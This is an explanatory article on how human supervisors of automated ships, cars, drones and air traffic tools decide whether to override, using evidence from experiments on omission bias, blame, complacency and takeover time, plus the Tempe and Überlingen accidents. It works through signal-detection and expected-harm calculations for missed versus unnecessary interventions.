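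Supervisors at sea see how a plan turns out only if they leave it alone. It usually turns out well, since even many poor plans don't end in a collision. Supervisors will therefore mostly learn that leaving the system alone was fine, which could raise their threshold for intervening. This is an inference from the road experiments, though, because nobody in them supervised an automated system. The Storfjorden test can't confirm it either, because half of its plans were unsound throughout.

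Rarity may also slow people's responses. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people who heard a warning just as a hazard began took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond when every trial contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when half did. The experiments differed in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole delay. *Safety in numbers* (Beanland, Lenné and Underwood, 2014) found that people in a simulated drive were slower to notice buses when buses were rare, and motorcycles when motorcycles were rare. A delay of about a second rarely matters on a ship, but it can determine whether a driver overrides the automation in time.

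### Why a good test score may not carry over to service

A simulator test in which half of the plans are unsound will tend to make supervisors look more willing to intervene than they would be at sea. In such a test, a supervisor with a d′ of 1.53 and a neutral threshold would score 78% on both sensitivity and specificity. If only 4% of plans were unsound in service, and the supervisor's threshold rose by 0.75, as it did for the drivers in the road experiment, sensitivity would fall to 51% and specificity would rise to 94%.

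Of 1,000 situations, 40 would need an override. With the neutral threshold, the supervisor would miss 9 of them and intervene unnecessarily 213 times. With the higher threshold, the supervisor would miss 20 and intervene unnecessarily 62 times. Total errors fall from 222 to 82, so becoming more cautious about overriding is not necessarily irrational. Whether it is wise depends on how much worse a missed intervention is than an unnecessary one.

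Something similar happens among professionals in their normal work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared how clinicians read the same mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, and in what appeared to be routine screening, where about 1% did. The clinicians found cancers in the laboratory that they missed in screening. They are unlikely to have been less motivated in screening, where they believed that real patients depended on them.

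Testing supervisors at a realistic base rate would avoid the problem, but it takes a very large number of runs. If 4% of plans are unsound, a test that needs 135 unsound plans would have to include 3,375 plans in total. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes the same dilemma for regulators, who must choose between simple checklists that may not work and realistic tests that take a lot of resources.

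It may be easier to separate skill from reluctance by measuring d′ in a balanced test and estimating the threshold from service records. With a d′ of 1.53 and 4% of plans unsound, a neutral supervisor would override about 24% of plans, while one with a threshold of 0.75 would override about 8%. The operator would only have to count overrides, not judge which ones were right. The exact share of unsound plans hardly matters, since at 1% instead of 4% the expected override rates would be 23% and 7%.

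The method assumes that d′ is the same in service as in the test. The road experiments support this for people who pay attention to every clip, but not for a supervisor who has stopped looking or no longer checks the plans.

### Doing nothing as the default

In veto mode, letting a bad plan through is an omission, while overriding a good plan is an act. People tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions (*omission bias*). If supervisors judge their own choices this way, veto mode should raise their threshold for overriding a plan.

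Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, ran some of the best-known experiments on how people judge harmful acts and omissions. In one story, a tennis player hopes that his opponent will eat a salad dressing that the opponent is allergic to. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it himself. Of the 57 participants, 65% judged saying nothing less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one judged it worse.

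Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated this experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one version of the story. Participants again judged the harmful act more harshly, by a little under half a standard deviation.

Another of Spranca and colleagues' stories is closer to steering a ship. A mechanic sees a runaway train heading for some workers and can switch it to a second track with other workers on it. Of 32 participants, 21 thought it was worse to switch the train towards three men than to let it run towards three men, and none thought letting it run was worse.

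Judging an act harshly is different from avoiding it when it would reduce the danger. In a medical example, participants rated a treatment with a 15% risk of brain damage against doing nothing, which carried a 20% risk. They favoured doing nothing in 13% of comparisons. When the risks were reversed, they favoured the more dangerous treatment in 2%. Most people therefore chose the safer option whether or not it required action, but their mistakes more often favoured inaction.

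*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found the same pattern of omission bias more generally, with an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). There were some signs of publication bias towards positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, so omission bias probably affects what supervisors do less than what they think of other people's mistakes.

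A planned turn complicates the prediction because, in veto mode, the ship changes course if the supervisor does nothing. A supervisor who prefers to keep things as they are might therefore override, even though overriding is an act. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov used hypothetical decisions to vary separately whether people acted and whether things changed. People always judged a harmful act to be worse than a harmful omission, and most of the experiments showed an overall preference for omission. This suggests that supervisors in veto mode would still tend to leave the system alone.

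In approval mode, by contrast, accepting a bad plan is an act if the ship stays on its present course when the supervisor doesn't respond. Omission bias should then make supervisors slower to accept the plan. But the officers tested by Jose and colleagues had to either accept the plan or take over the vessel. Both were acts, so omission bias gives no clear reason to expect officers to favour either one.

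The research on omission bias comes from written stories and hypothetical choices, not from collision avoidance. The Storfjorden students worked in veto mode, and as a group they overrode exactly as often as they should have. This is weak evidence against a strong omission bias, but there was no approval-mode group for comparison, and some students overrode only to avoid waiting for the countdown. A proper test would give the same plans to two groups, one in each mode, and compare their thresholds.

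Regret is a less convincing explanation. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, describe an example in which people expect an investor to feel worse about losing money by switching shares than about losing the same amount by keeping them. A supervisor who expected to regret a bad override more than a bad decision to do nothing would be reluctant to override. But when Jamison and colleagues asked about regret in the tennis story and another moral scenario, people expected more regret after doing nothing than after acting.

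### Who gets the blame?

Supervisors may also hold back because they expect more blame for intervening than for doing nothing. *The omission strategy* argues that people choose omissions partly because others condemn omissions less than actions. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports that players in one money-sharing experiment more often let a selfish default take effect when another participant could punish them, but the paper's own experiment found no preference for omission.

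Awad and Levine (2020) provide more direct evidence about blame from five studies in which people read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the supervising driver swerves off a safe course and into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the car is already heading for the pedestrian and the driver fails to swerve away.

An earlier version of the work, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the average ratings of blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale:

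| Role of the person rated | Swerved wrongly | Failed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising an automated car (study 1) | 87 | 73 |
| Supervising an automated car (study 2) | 83 | 70 |
| Supervising a human driver (study 1) | 84 | 74 |
| Driving alone (study 2) | 85 | 76 |

People blamed a supervisor 13 or 14 points more for a fatal override than for a fatal failure to override. The automated car had also made a mistake in the missed interventions, but sharing blame with it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a person driving alone also got 9 points less blame for failing to swerve. Brake failure may explain some of the gap. The car's brakes had failed only in the missed interventions, which gave readers something else to blame.

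The order also reversed in a study where every choice killed someone, and people blamed a missed intervention more than a wrongful override. They gave the supervisor 42 points of blame for failing to swerve away from five pedestrians and into one, and 38 for swerving away from one and into five.

Awad and Levine worry that drivers could learn not to correct the machine, hoping that it will take the blame. Their results suggest that this would only partly work. When both the car and its human supervisor made a mistake, people blamed the supervisor more (73 points against 57 in study 1, and 70 against 60 in study 2). The same pattern appeared in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read realistic newspaper stories.

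All of these ratings concern accidents in which someone died, whereas most unnecessary interventions on a ship end harmlessly. Suppose that one unnecessary intervention in 50 leads to an accident, compared with one missed intervention in five. With the ratings from study 1, the average blame would be less than 2 points for an unnecessary intervention and about 15 for a missed one. Fear of blame for an accident should then make supervisors *more* willing to intervene. Blame would make them less willing only if they also faced enough criticism for harmless interventions, for example from a manager who complains about delays.

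Participants in the blame studies judged someone else's collision-avoidance decision after a crash. They had no controls and no plan to accept or reject. To test whether expected blame changes the threshold, researchers would have to vary what they tell supervisors in advance about how others will judge their errors, and then measure the threshold (c).

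## Why do supervisors miss failures that they are there to catch?

Fear of blame and a preference for inaction can only affect supervisors who already suspect that something is wrong. Many missed interventions start earlier, when the supervisor doesn't notice the fault, sees it but assumes that the system will deal with it, or works out what to do too late.

### What each correct decision requires

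In the earlier example, the cargo ship's planned turn leads towards an undetected fishing boat. To stop the turn, the supervisor has to see the boat and project the new course far enough ahead to realise that it leads there. They then have to find a manoeuvre that avoids both the boat and the ferry, such as slowing to 5 knots, because most people will hesitate to take over a ship if they don't know what to do with it. Finally, they have to take control within four minutes of the alarm.

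To catch a failure, the supervisor must succeed at all four steps, so the probabilities of success multiply. If each is 90%, sensitivity is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each is 80%, it is about 41%.

Leaving a sound turn alone requires none of this. In veto mode, even a supervisor who is asleep gets a correct non-intervention.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a supervisor pays attention in a share *a* of situations. When attentive, they override a share *h* of unsound plans and a share *f* of sound ones. When inattentive, they do nothing. Then:

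Sensitivity = a × h

Specificity = 1 − a × f

Suppose an attentive supervisor intervenes in 85% of the cases that need it (h) and 15% of those that don't (f). Sensitivity and specificity are then both 85%. If the same person pays attention only 70% of the time and doesn't intervene otherwise, sensitivity falls to about 60% and specificity rises to about 90%. A reluctant supervisor with a high decision threshold can produce the same rates, so the two rates alone can't distinguish reluctance from inattention. The model can overstate the specificity of inattentive supervisors, because someone who looks up in alarm may grab the controls without checking anything.

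Two test-track experiments, one in Virginia and one in Sweden, come close to showing the same behaviour with opposite results. In both, a car followed another vehicle at about 70 km/h until an obstacle was about 60 metres ahead. The car avoided the obstacle by itself in the Virginia experiment, but the driver had to avoid it in the Swedish one.

In the Virginia experiment (Britten and Hankey, 2023, in *Human Factors of Driving Automation*), a driver in the back seat secretly played the part of the automation and braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. Of the 34 people in the front seat whose behaviour the cameras recorded, two intervened, which gives a specificity of 94%.

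Just before the manoeuvre, 12 of the 34 drivers were looking away from the road ahead. None of them intervened, so their specificity was 100%, compared with 91% for the 22 who were looking ahead. The difference is too small to mean much, but people can get a perfect score on this measure without watching the road. The researchers had told them that they did not need to watch in this mode, so looking away wasn't careless, and drivers generally looked towards the box once the manoeuvre began. But the overall specificity of 94% doesn't measure how many drivers had judged the manoeuvre to be sound.

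### Watching the obstacle and expecting the car to react

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports Swedish experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front suddenly left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not respond for 76 of the drivers, who had to steer or brake themselves. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

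*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reports that, among these 76 drivers, 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. The researchers had told them beforehand that it might not, and had named objects in the lane as an example. Of the drivers who crashed, 77% also said that they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late. Victor and colleagues call this an *expectation mismatch*. These drivers completed the first step, seeing the obstacle, but failed at the second because they predicted that the car would avoid it.

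The obstacle came into view 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle at about 8 seconds, and reappeared at about 3 seconds. A driver who expected the car to brake, and waited to see whether it did, had little time left to intervene once it was clear that it wouldn't.

The researchers required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and these drivers crashed about as often as the others. Reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but did not prevent the crashes.

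Attention may still have mattered. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Looking at the obstacle in the last few seconds may not make up for that.

Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, which suggests that trust led them to wait. However, they rated their trust after the event, and a driver who had just crashed without intervening might report high trust because it explains why they didn't act.

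The Swedish drivers were also not compared with a group driving manually, and some might have hit the obstacle even without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, makes this comparison. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later at Level 2 than in manual driving, with less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most acted before the hazard forced them to.

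Expectations may develop differently at sea, where the supervisor can watch a manoeuvre for several minutes. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) measured the trust of 26 people as an automated ship dealt with a vessel approaching from starboard (*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*). Trust grew during routine navigation, fell sharply while the ship was choosing and carrying out its manoeuvre, and then partly recovered. Trust was lower when the ship acted much too early or at the last moment.

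A drop in trust when the system presents a plan could help if it makes supervisors check the plan more carefully. But if the system fails to detect the other vessel, it presents no plan to prompt that check, and trust might keep growing. Song and colleagues measured trust rather than interventions, so both effects are speculative.

### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists described these problems long before supervised driving automation reached the public. *Complacency* means checking a system less than one should because one trusts it too much. *Automation bias* means relying on the system's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself.

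In a classic 1993 experiment on complacency, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a simple flight simulation with two tasks to do by hand while automation monitored the engine. The volunteers missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task.

Complacency in this sense is partly a way of dividing attention among competing tasks. Once an alarm had called the student navigators in the Storfjorden simulator to a ship's bridge, they had only that ship to deal with, so this kind of complacency was unlikely to appear in the test. A supervisor watching several ships at once would be at greater risk of it.

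In an experiment on automation bias published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who monitored a set of gauges with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid more often missed events that it did not signal (errors of omission). They also followed wrong advice from the aid even though fully reliable gauges contradicted it (errors of commission).

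The terms "error of omission" and "error of commission" can be confusing in collision avoidance, because both errors lead to missed interventions. A supervisor who overlooks a fishing boat because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission. A supervisor who accepts the system's turn towards a boat visible from the window makes an error of commission, even in veto mode, where accepting the turn only means doing nothing.

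Relying on an imperfect system can also be reasonable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* explains that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks, but it cites evidence that aids with a reliability below about 70–75% can leave people worse off than having no aid. It also reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expected it to be flawless and then react strongly to its errors. That would tend to cause unnecessary interventions, so supervisors can go wrong by trusting automation too little as well as too much.

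### When the supervisor's mind wanders

If complacency frees attention, people's minds should wander more when the automation is more reliable. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested this with 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory, who supervised a simulated drone.

About every 45 seconds, the drone's autopilot steered left or right around an obstacle. Sometimes it steered toward another obstacle, and the volunteer had to press a button to make the drone descend. Each volunteer did two 50-minute sessions on separate days. The autopilot made an error in 27 of 67 trials (40%) in one session and 5 of 67 (7%) in the other. Every two minutes or so, a second screen showed a question about what the volunteer had just been thinking.

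The volunteers trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating their trust at an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the less reliable one. But their minds did not wander significantly more when they supervised it. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten, and reliability had no clear effect on this increase.

With 16 people, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect of reliability. The volunteers were also new to the task, and complacency may take longer to develop. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor's mind can wander even when they expect the autopilot to make a mistake in two trials out of five.

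When their minds were wandering, the volunteers rated the task as less demanding, and their pupils were smaller. They also blinked more often when their thoughts had nothing to do with the task. Gouraud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the volunteers were taking in less information from the screen. The experiment couldn't test whether this made them miss more collisions, because none of the thought reports usable for the comparison came just after a missed collision.

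### Slower recovery when the automation does more

The amount of work the automation does may also affect how well people catch its failures. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. The students had to keep aircraft apart while accepting flights into their sector and handing them off.

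For half the students, the automation found pairs of aircraft that were going to come too close and moved one aircraft in each pair to a higher altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs needed action. Both versions failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to resolve without help.

Students with the more active automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed. The share they resolved did not differ significantly between the two groups. A 12-second delay would hardly matter to the cargo ship's supervisor, who has four minutes, but the Swedish drivers had only three seconds after the obstacle reappeared.

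When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were more likely to resolve the next conflict that it missed, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that trust causes misses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better sense of what the automation will and won't do. An earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust made people slower, but the new one did not reproduce that result. Trust may be a poor predictor unless we also know whether it is justified.

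Workload and fatigue had clearer effects. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, and 1.4 times less likely for each extra point of fatigue. So supervisors can miss failures from being too busy as well as from being bored.

### Faults that the instruments hide

In the doctoral thesis *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Newcastle University), Chan (2024) tested whether seafarers would notice faults in a ship's steering and navigation systems. In the first simulator study, 50 officers and cadets each completed three 20-minute exercises, with paperwork to do as on a real watch.

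In one exercise, the rudder shifted by 7.5 degrees and the ship began to turn. The radar showed the turn, and 90% of participants reacted. In another, the gyrocompass, which tells the autopilot the ship's heading, began to drift. The autopilot followed the drift and took the ship off course, while the heading display continued to show the original course. Only 30% reacted, about half of them only after an alarm indicated that the ship was off track.

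Chan attributes the difference to people's trust in automation. That may be part of the reason, but the compass fault was also hidden on the main instruments, where the rudder fault was visible. To catch the compass fault, participants had to notice the movement of clouds or other ships, hear the magnetic compass clicking, or compare the main gyrocompass with the backup. A person with no particular trust in automation could easily have missed it too.

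Those who did react often failed to diagnose the problem. Chan reports that many switched to manual steering, corrected the course and then switched the autopilot back on. This counts as a correct intervention, but the autopilot was still following a faulty compass.

The second study gave 60 participants more time. All had at least 12 months of navigational experience at sea, the exercise lasted 30 minutes, and the compass drifted more slowly. The numbers fell at each stage:

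| Stage reached | Participants out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Took some initial action about the change of course | About 30 |
| Recognised a fault and alerted the captain | 18 |
| Switched the autopilot to the backup gyrocompass | 8 |
| Completed the correct diagnosis | 3 |

The overall recognition rate was again 30%, but this figure combines two groups who had watched different training videos and performed very differently. Many people evidently noticed that something was wrong but did not identify the problem.

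General awareness of the situation did not explain who caught the fault. After the exercise, Chan asked participants about their ship's speed and heading, the surrounding traffic and the alarms. Those who had missed the fault scored slightly higher than those who had caught it, though the difference was not significant. The amount of paperwork participants completed was also not significantly related to whether they recognised the fault. A supervisor can apparently have a good picture of the traffic and still not realise that the autopilot is steering the wrong course.

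### How long it takes to take over

A supervisor who is not already at the controls needs time to reach them and understand the situation. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners, people qualified to command a ship, about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. Until the call, the ship had been running without the master, much as an automated ship would.

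The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. For their most stressful call, they recalled having 8.1 minutes available and using 3.1 of them, which left five minutes to act.

These averages would leave barely enough time in the cargo ship example. A master called when the alarm sounded would be ready after about three minutes and have one minute left to notice the fishing boat and decide to override. But nine of the 47 said they would need five minutes in an emergency, and the longest estimate was ten. Those masters would miss the deadline even if they made no mistakes.

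More experienced masters did not report being faster. The source of the warning seems to have mattered more. Of 37 masters who rated their most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover was effective and 18 said the bridge alarms were. A supervisor called to help an automated ship may have only alarms and displays to rely on.

These are recollections, and people may misremember how quickly they reacted under stress. A remote operator already at a console would also not have to walk to the bridge. Wróbel and colleagues mention estimates of around 20 seconds or more for people already in the control room, though an operator there still has to find the fault and choose a manoeuvre.

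### Which experiments can show an asymmetry?

Most of these studies did not count both unnecessary and missed interventions, so they cannot show that supervisors are better at leaving the system alone than at overriding it.

| Study | Missed interventions | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues; Pipkorn and colleagues | 21 of 76 drivers crashed | Not measured |
| Chan, second study | 42 of 60 did not recognise the fault | Not measured |
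| Britten and Hankey | Not measured | 2 of 34 drivers intervened |
| Wróbel and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gouraud and colleagues | 13% and 8% of autopilot errors | About 5% and 2% of sound manoeuvres |
| Griffiths and colleagues | No significant difference between groups | Fewer with the more active automation |

The 22-point gap between the first and third rows compares different people who had different instructions. In Sweden, drivers had to supervise the car at all times, and 72% avoided the obstacle when they needed to act. In Virginia, drivers were free to look away, and 94% left the car alone when they didn't need to act.

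The drone experiment offers a fairer comparison, because the same 16 people faced both sound and unsound manoeuvres. They caught 87% of the autopilot's errors when it erred often and 92% when it erred rarely. Gouraud and colleagues print these results under the opposite conditions, which must be a mistake, because the volunteers could not have caught an average of 23 errors in a session that contained only five. The volunteers also ordered about two unnecessary descents per session when errors were common and 1.5 when they were rare. They therefore left alone about 95% of the 40 sound manoeuvres in a session when errors were common, and about 98% of the 62 when errors were rare (their specificity).

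Specificity was therefore higher than sensitivity by about 8 percentage points in one session and 6 in the other. This is only modest support for the asymmetry, because the researchers did not design the experiment to measure performance and did not test whether the gap was significant. The session with few errors had only five, so missing one lowered a person's sensitivity by 20 points.

The task was also much easier than supervising a ship. An orange circle appeared around any obstacle that the drone was about to hit, and pressing a single button avoided the collision. The volunteers didn't have to project the drone's path or think of a better manoeuvre. If those steps cause more misses, the gap should be larger on a real bridge, but this experiment can't confirm that.

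In the air traffic experiment, students with the more active automation were slower to catch its failures but also raised fewer false alarms about aircraft that were not in conflict. This could reflect a shift towards passivity, but the less active automation also highlighted pairs that would pass close to each other safely, which may have prompted extra interventions. A false alarm in this task also meant trying to separate two aircraft that were already safe, not overriding a sound manoeuvre by the automation.

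The car experiments could answer the question more directly if each driver met several obstacles and the car avoided only some of them. Researchers could then measure sensitivity and specificity in the same drivers. Recording where the drivers looked would also show how many correct non-interventions came from drivers who had checked what the car was doing.

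## Does a missed intervention matter more than an unnecessary one?

People usually worry more about missed interventions because, when an override is needed, the software has already failed and often nobody else can stop the manoeuvre. If the supervisor lets the cargo ship turn towards the undetected fishing boat, the ship may run it down. Taking over needlessly and slowing from 12 knots to 5 for a quarter of an hour would make the ship about nine minutes late.

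Which error matters more depends on how often each one happens and how much harm it does on average. Most manoeuvres are sound, so supervisors have far more opportunities to intervene unnecessarily than to miss a necessary intervention. Many missed interventions end harmlessly, since a clumsy plan can still clear the other ship, and some unnecessary interventions end badly. It is therefore a little unfair to compare a disastrous missed intervention with a typical unnecessary one.

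### Adding up the harm

Expected harm per encounter = p(1 − sensitivity)H_miss + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)H_unneeded

Here p is the base rate, H_miss is the average harm of a missed intervention, and H_unneeded is the average harm of an unnecessary one. Each H is the extra harm compared with a correct decision. Both must use the same unit, such as money or injuries.

Take a supervisor with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and suppose that 50 of 1,000 encounters need an override. The supervisor misses 20 of the 50 and intervenes unnecessarily in 95 of the other 950. Missed interventions therefore do more harm in total only if each one does more than 95/20 = 4.75 times as much harm as an unnecessary one. In general:

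Break-even ratio = (1 − p)(1 − specificity) / [p(1 − sensitivity)]

The break-even ratio depends heavily on how often an override is needed. For the same supervisor, it is about 250 if one encounter in a thousand needs an override, about 25 if one in a hundred does, and only 0.25 in a simulator test where half the plans are unsound.

Suppose that one missed intervention in five and one unnecessary intervention in 50 lead to an accident, and that the accidents are equally severe. The harm ratio is then 10. With a base rate of 5%, the 20 missed interventions cause four accidents and the 95 unnecessary ones cause about two. If better software cuts the base rate to 1%, the supervisor misses only four faults, which cause 0.8 accidents, but still intervenes unnecessarily 99 times, causing about two. Unnecessary interventions now cause more accidents than missed ones, even though the supervisor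 performs no differently.

### How strong should the evidence be?

Knowing which error does more total harm doesn't tell the supervisor when to override. For that we need to look at a single encounter.

The *likelihood ratio* L of the supervisor's evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence if the plan is unsound, divided by the probability of seeing it if the plan is sound. If p is the probability that the plan is unsound before the evidence is considered, then by Bayes' rule the odds afterwards are L × p/(1 − p).

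Leaving the system alone does harm if the plan is unsound, and overriding does harm if it is sound. Overriding is the better choice when the odds multiplied by H_miss exceed H_unneeded, which gives:

Override if L > [(1 − p)/p] × (H_unneeded/H_miss)

If 5% of plans are unsound, sound plans outnumber unsound ones by 19 to 1. If missed and unnecessary interventions are equally harmful, the supervisor should override only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely under an unsound plan as under a sound one. If a missed intervention does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the threshold falls to 0.19, so the supervisor should override even when the evidence is five times as likely under a sound plan.

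If a missed intervention does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, overriding the system is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 101. The chance is already 1 in 20 before the supervisor has checked anything, so they should take control by default and leave the system alone only if their check brings the chance below about 1%.

The next table applies the rule to supervisors who can tell sound plans from unsound ones as well as the supervisor above (a d′ of about 1.53). It uses the bell-curve model with equal spreads, in which the logarithm of the likelihood-ratio threshold equals d′ × c.

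| Harm of a missed intervention, relative to an unnecessary one | Best threshold for L | Missed interventions per 1,000 encounters | Unnecessary interventions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 44 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 18 | 112 |
| 19 | 1 | 11 | 210 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 1.6 | 592 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 917 |

The original supervisor missed 20 necessary interventions and made 95 unnecessary ones. Its threshold is best if a missed intervention is about 8.6 times as harmful as an unnecessary one, because lowering the threshold slightly would add about 8.6 unnecessary interventions for each extra fault caught.

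So if the true harm ratio is 6, missed interventions do most of the harm, yet the supervisor should be slightly more reluctant to override. The ratio would have to be higher to justify more intervention.

The supervisor stops 30 unsound plans but also makes 95 unnecessary interventions. If a missed intervention is less than about 3.2 times (95/30) as bad as an unnecessary one, the ship would be better off without a supervisor.

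### Could any operation bear 592 unnecessary interventions?

With a harm ratio of 100, moving to the best threshold reduces total harm from 2,095 to about 753, counting the harm of one unnecessary intervention as 1. However, the supervisor takes control more often, in about 641 of 1,000 encounters instead of 125. If each override takes 15 minutes, manual ship handling increases from 31 hours to 160.

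An officer on the bridge could manage this, because officers on conventional ships already handle every encounter themselves, but the automation would then save them little work. A person ashore supervising eight ships, as the Storfjorden students imagined doing, would sometimes have to steer two at once while the other six went unwatched. The average harm of an unnecessary intervention would therefore rise with the number of interventions, but the formula treats it as fixed.

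Overriding in every encounter would produce a total harm of 950, only about a quarter more than the best threshold produces. If a missed intervention is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary one and 5% of plans are unsound, it is sensible to conclude that the system isn't ready to steer the ship.

Better software, or a supervisor better able to tell sound plans from unsound ones, would help much more than a supervisor more willing to override. If only 0.5% of plans were unsound, the best threshold at the same harm ratio would give about two missed and 111 unnecessary interventions per 1,000 encounters, so the original supervisor's threshold would be about right. If 5% of plans were still unsound but the supervisor's d′ rose to 3, the best threshold would give one missed and 163 unnecessary interventions.

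Supervisors can also vary their threshold for intervening with what is at stake. They can reasonably override on weak evidence if the ship might be heading for a rock, and wait for strong evidence if the worst outcome is a detour. A single harm ratio for all encounters does not account for this.

### The missed intervention in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much harm one missed intervention can do. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat, when a woman began to push a bicycle across the road.

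The automated driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. It kept tracking her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Fortune (2019), it first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times, and its design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking system was specified to handle. Uber had designed the software to leave emergency braking to the operator when a crash was unavoidable and braking could only make it less severe.

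The operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, much too late to count as an intervention. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Braking unnecessarily on the same road would normally have delayed the car by a few seconds, so the harm ratio here was very large. Uber had made it larger by switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, which the NTSB found removed a layer of safety. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's functions available again while its own system was driving. According to Fortune, Uber also told the NTSB that its new software would have started to brake more than four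 seconds before the original impact.

With these protections in place, the same lapse of attention might have done little harm. The harm from a missed intervention therefore depends heavily on what else can stop the vehicle. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

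### Acting against a correct instruction at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, the German accident investigators. Both aircraft had a collision avoidance system that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The pilots carry out these instructions themselves.

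According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, the flight recorders and air traffic control tapes showed that the Tu-154's crew were already descending on a controller's instruction when their collision avoidance system issued a command to climb. They kept descending. Seven seconds later the controller repeated the instruction to descend, which may have confirmed their decision. They also ignored a later command to increase the climb. The 757's crew had obeyed their system's command to descend, so both aircraft were descending towards the same point.

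The Tu-154's crew were choosing between conflicting instructions. On the cockpit recording, one member mentions the instruction to climb, and another says the controller is guiding them down. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the final investigation criticised the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide most widely, and also found the international rules ambiguous about how pilots should respond to collision avoidance systems.

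This had the essential feature of an unnecessary intervention, since people rejected the sound manoeuvre the system proposed and chose a worse one. It wasn't strictly an override, because the crew had been flying the aircraft all along.

Rejecting the instruction was so dangerous because the other aircraft followed its own. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had pointed out this risk four years earlier. The system's logic assumes that both aircraft will follow its advice, and if only one does, a bad situation can become worse. If the 757 had stayed level, the Tu-154 might well have passed safely below it.

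Most rejected instructions did not end in a collision. In the 1990s, pilots ignored or incorrectly followed 30 to 50% of the system's instructions, according to the National Research Council, and only a minority of those who ignored one were obeying a controller. Some had learned to distrust the system because of its false alarms, so not every rejection was a mistake. If even a small share of rejections had led to a collision, mid-air collisions would have been common. Rejecting an instruction therefore did little harm on average, even though the harm at Überlingen was as great as in almost any missed intervention.

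We can't estimate the harm ratio from either accident. Investigators study the few errors that end in disaster, but an estimate of the average would also have to count the harmless errors that nobody reports, such as a supervisor looking away for five seconds on an empty road.

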